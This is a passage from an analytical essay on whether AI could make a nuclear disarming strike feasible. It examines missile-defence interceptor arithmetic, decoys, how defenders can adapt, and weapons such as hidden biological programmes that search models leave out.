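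The surprise attack also depends on the defender keeping its launchers in garrison, which the defender can change. In the example above, the attacker had a 77% chance of finding all five submarines. If the defender also kept ten launchers permanently in the field, and the attacker had the same 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 15 weapons would fall to 46%. This would require no new technology, but the defender would have to pay for the patrols and accept a higher risk of accidents, which is presumably why Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison while they feel safe.

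### Missile defence as a remedy for misses

Pimpale expects that even a well-planned attack would miss some weapons, so his plan depends on shooting down whatever the enemy fires in return. He puts the current American force at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If 20 warheads survived the attack and the defender fired two interceptors at each, the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 1%. To have at least a 95% chance, the defender would need eight interceptors per warhead, or 160 in total.

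If the search missed one submarine, which Winter-Levy thinks could carry 200 warheads, the defender would need 11 interceptors for each warhead, or 2,200 altogether. Pimpale thinks AI could make thousands of ground-based interceptors affordable. If interceptor failures were independent, missile defence could therefore allow a disarming strike to succeed even when the search missed one submarine.

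Failures are unlikely to be independent. Warheads coast through space for much of their flight, and light decoys can travel alongside them. APS (2025), a report on missile defence by the American Physical Society, lists such countermeasures and direct attacks on the defence among the challenges of interception in space. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defender cannot tell apart from it, the defender needs 22,000 interceptors instead of 2,200. If a decoy fools every interceptor in the same way, firing more interceptors at it will not help.

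Pimpale also proposes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. These could in principle hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls the share of the constellation that is available at a given time the absentee ratio. If one interceptor in 1,000 is close enough when a submarine fires 20 missiles, a constellation of 100,000 has 100 available, or five per missile. If each has a 55% chance of a hit, the chance of stopping all 20 missiles is about 69%.

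Better radar could reduce the interceptors needed. According to Press, new semiconductors have made some American naval radars 35 times more sensitive, which lets the defender see whether an interceptor has hit before firing another. In ideal conditions, checking each shot would cut the average from 11 interceptors per warhead to fewer than two (1 ÷ 0.55). But the defender would have less than half an hour and would have to judge each hit correctly. A damaged decoy or a cloud of debris could lead it to stop firing too soon.

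Cost is the main point of disagreement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy cited about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale would reply that AI could cut such costs by orders of magnitude. But decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, and AI could make both cheaper. If both prices fell by the same factor, neither side would gain an advantage. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on AI helping one side much more than the other, which is why his scenario gives one country a large lead.

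An enemy could also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, and a state might smuggle a nuclear device into a port before a war begins. An interceptor designed to hit missiles in space could not stop either.

### Whether hiders can adapt in time

Pimpale concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, and that the ability to retaliate tends to be easier to preserve than to destroy. He still expects an attacker with better AI to win, because it could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next one. He estimates that the attacker could go from a sufficient AI lead to a usable disarming capability in two to five years.

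Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the defender has the easier task. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they point out that many useful countermeasures need no advanced technology. Even with worse AI than the attacker's, a country can put netting over roads, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage.

In two to five years, a government could put up netting and build decoys, but it probably could not replace a noisy submarine fleet. The Soviet Union needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures after it learned in the late 1960s that the Americans were tracking its submarines. An AI lead of that length could therefore be decisive against a country that relies on noisy submarines, but much less useful against one with many mobile launchers.

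The defender also has to know that it is in danger. Building 100,000 interceptors would be hard to hide, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as, for example, a data centre. Software is much less visible. Winter-Levy warns that if AI suddenly allowed a state to learn far more from data it already collects, its rivals might not notice, and there could be a dangerous period before they responded. This is the most worrying version of the argument about launchers, because it needs no new satellites. But software can only find what the sensors have recorded. Analysing years of pictures and messages might reveal a crew's habits, but it could not locate a launcher that had spent the whole week in a tunnel.

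Hiders can use AI too. A crew with good software could plan its movements around every known satellite, and decoys could copy the routes and timing of real launchers as well as their shape. Edward Geist thinks AI may improve deception. He also argues that some of the search problems may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Press expects searchers to gain more than hiders, because machine learning is good at finding faint patterns and will have more and more examples to learn from. He notes that even sceptics accept that commanders will feel less sure their own weapons are safe.

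In response, governments may build more warheads, put launchers on the road more often, or let junior officers order a launch in case an attack cuts them off from their superiors. These steps make retaliation more likely to succeed, but they also raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

An attacker who gained an advantage would still have to trust it. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would accept this without question. Every part of the attack would have to work on the first attempt. An attacker could practise following real submarines for years, as the US Navy did, but could not practise destroying them all while also hitting silos, garrisons and command networks. AI might run millions of simulations, but their results would depend on what the attacker already knew about its enemy.

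Ludvik observes that stronger powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals in past crises, but none of those crises ended in one. The stronger powers held back partly because they feared missing a weapon, but also because they worried about conventional retaliation, allies and international norms. Their restraint is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about whether a complete search is possible.

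### Weapons that the models leave out

The results differ partly because analysts make different assumptions about warning and about how the hider responds.

| Analysis | Warning before the attack | Hider's response | Weapons considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieber and Press on North Korea | Some launchers have dispersed | Discussed, but not part of the road coverage figures | Mobile launchers |
| MacDonald | The attacker must track launchers over time | Crews use countermeasures | Mobile launchers |
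| CSIS on China | Calculated for both peacetime and high alert | The force grows, but dispersal practices stay much the same | Silos and mobile launchers |
| Pimpale | None, in the version he thinks most feasible | The hider adapts, but too slowly | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers |

All four start from types of weapon the attacker already knows about. An attacker can estimate how fast a launcher drives or how loud a submarine is, and can usually make a reasonable guess at how many there are. A state that feared a disarming strike might turn to other weapons instead. Pimpale himself includes biological weapons among the possible responses to a growing threat. The Soviet programme showed that a state can hide such weapons for many years in laboratories that appear ordinary. More satellites would shorten the gaps between observations of a known launcher, but the search-area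 formula cannot be applied to a weapon that nobody has seen.
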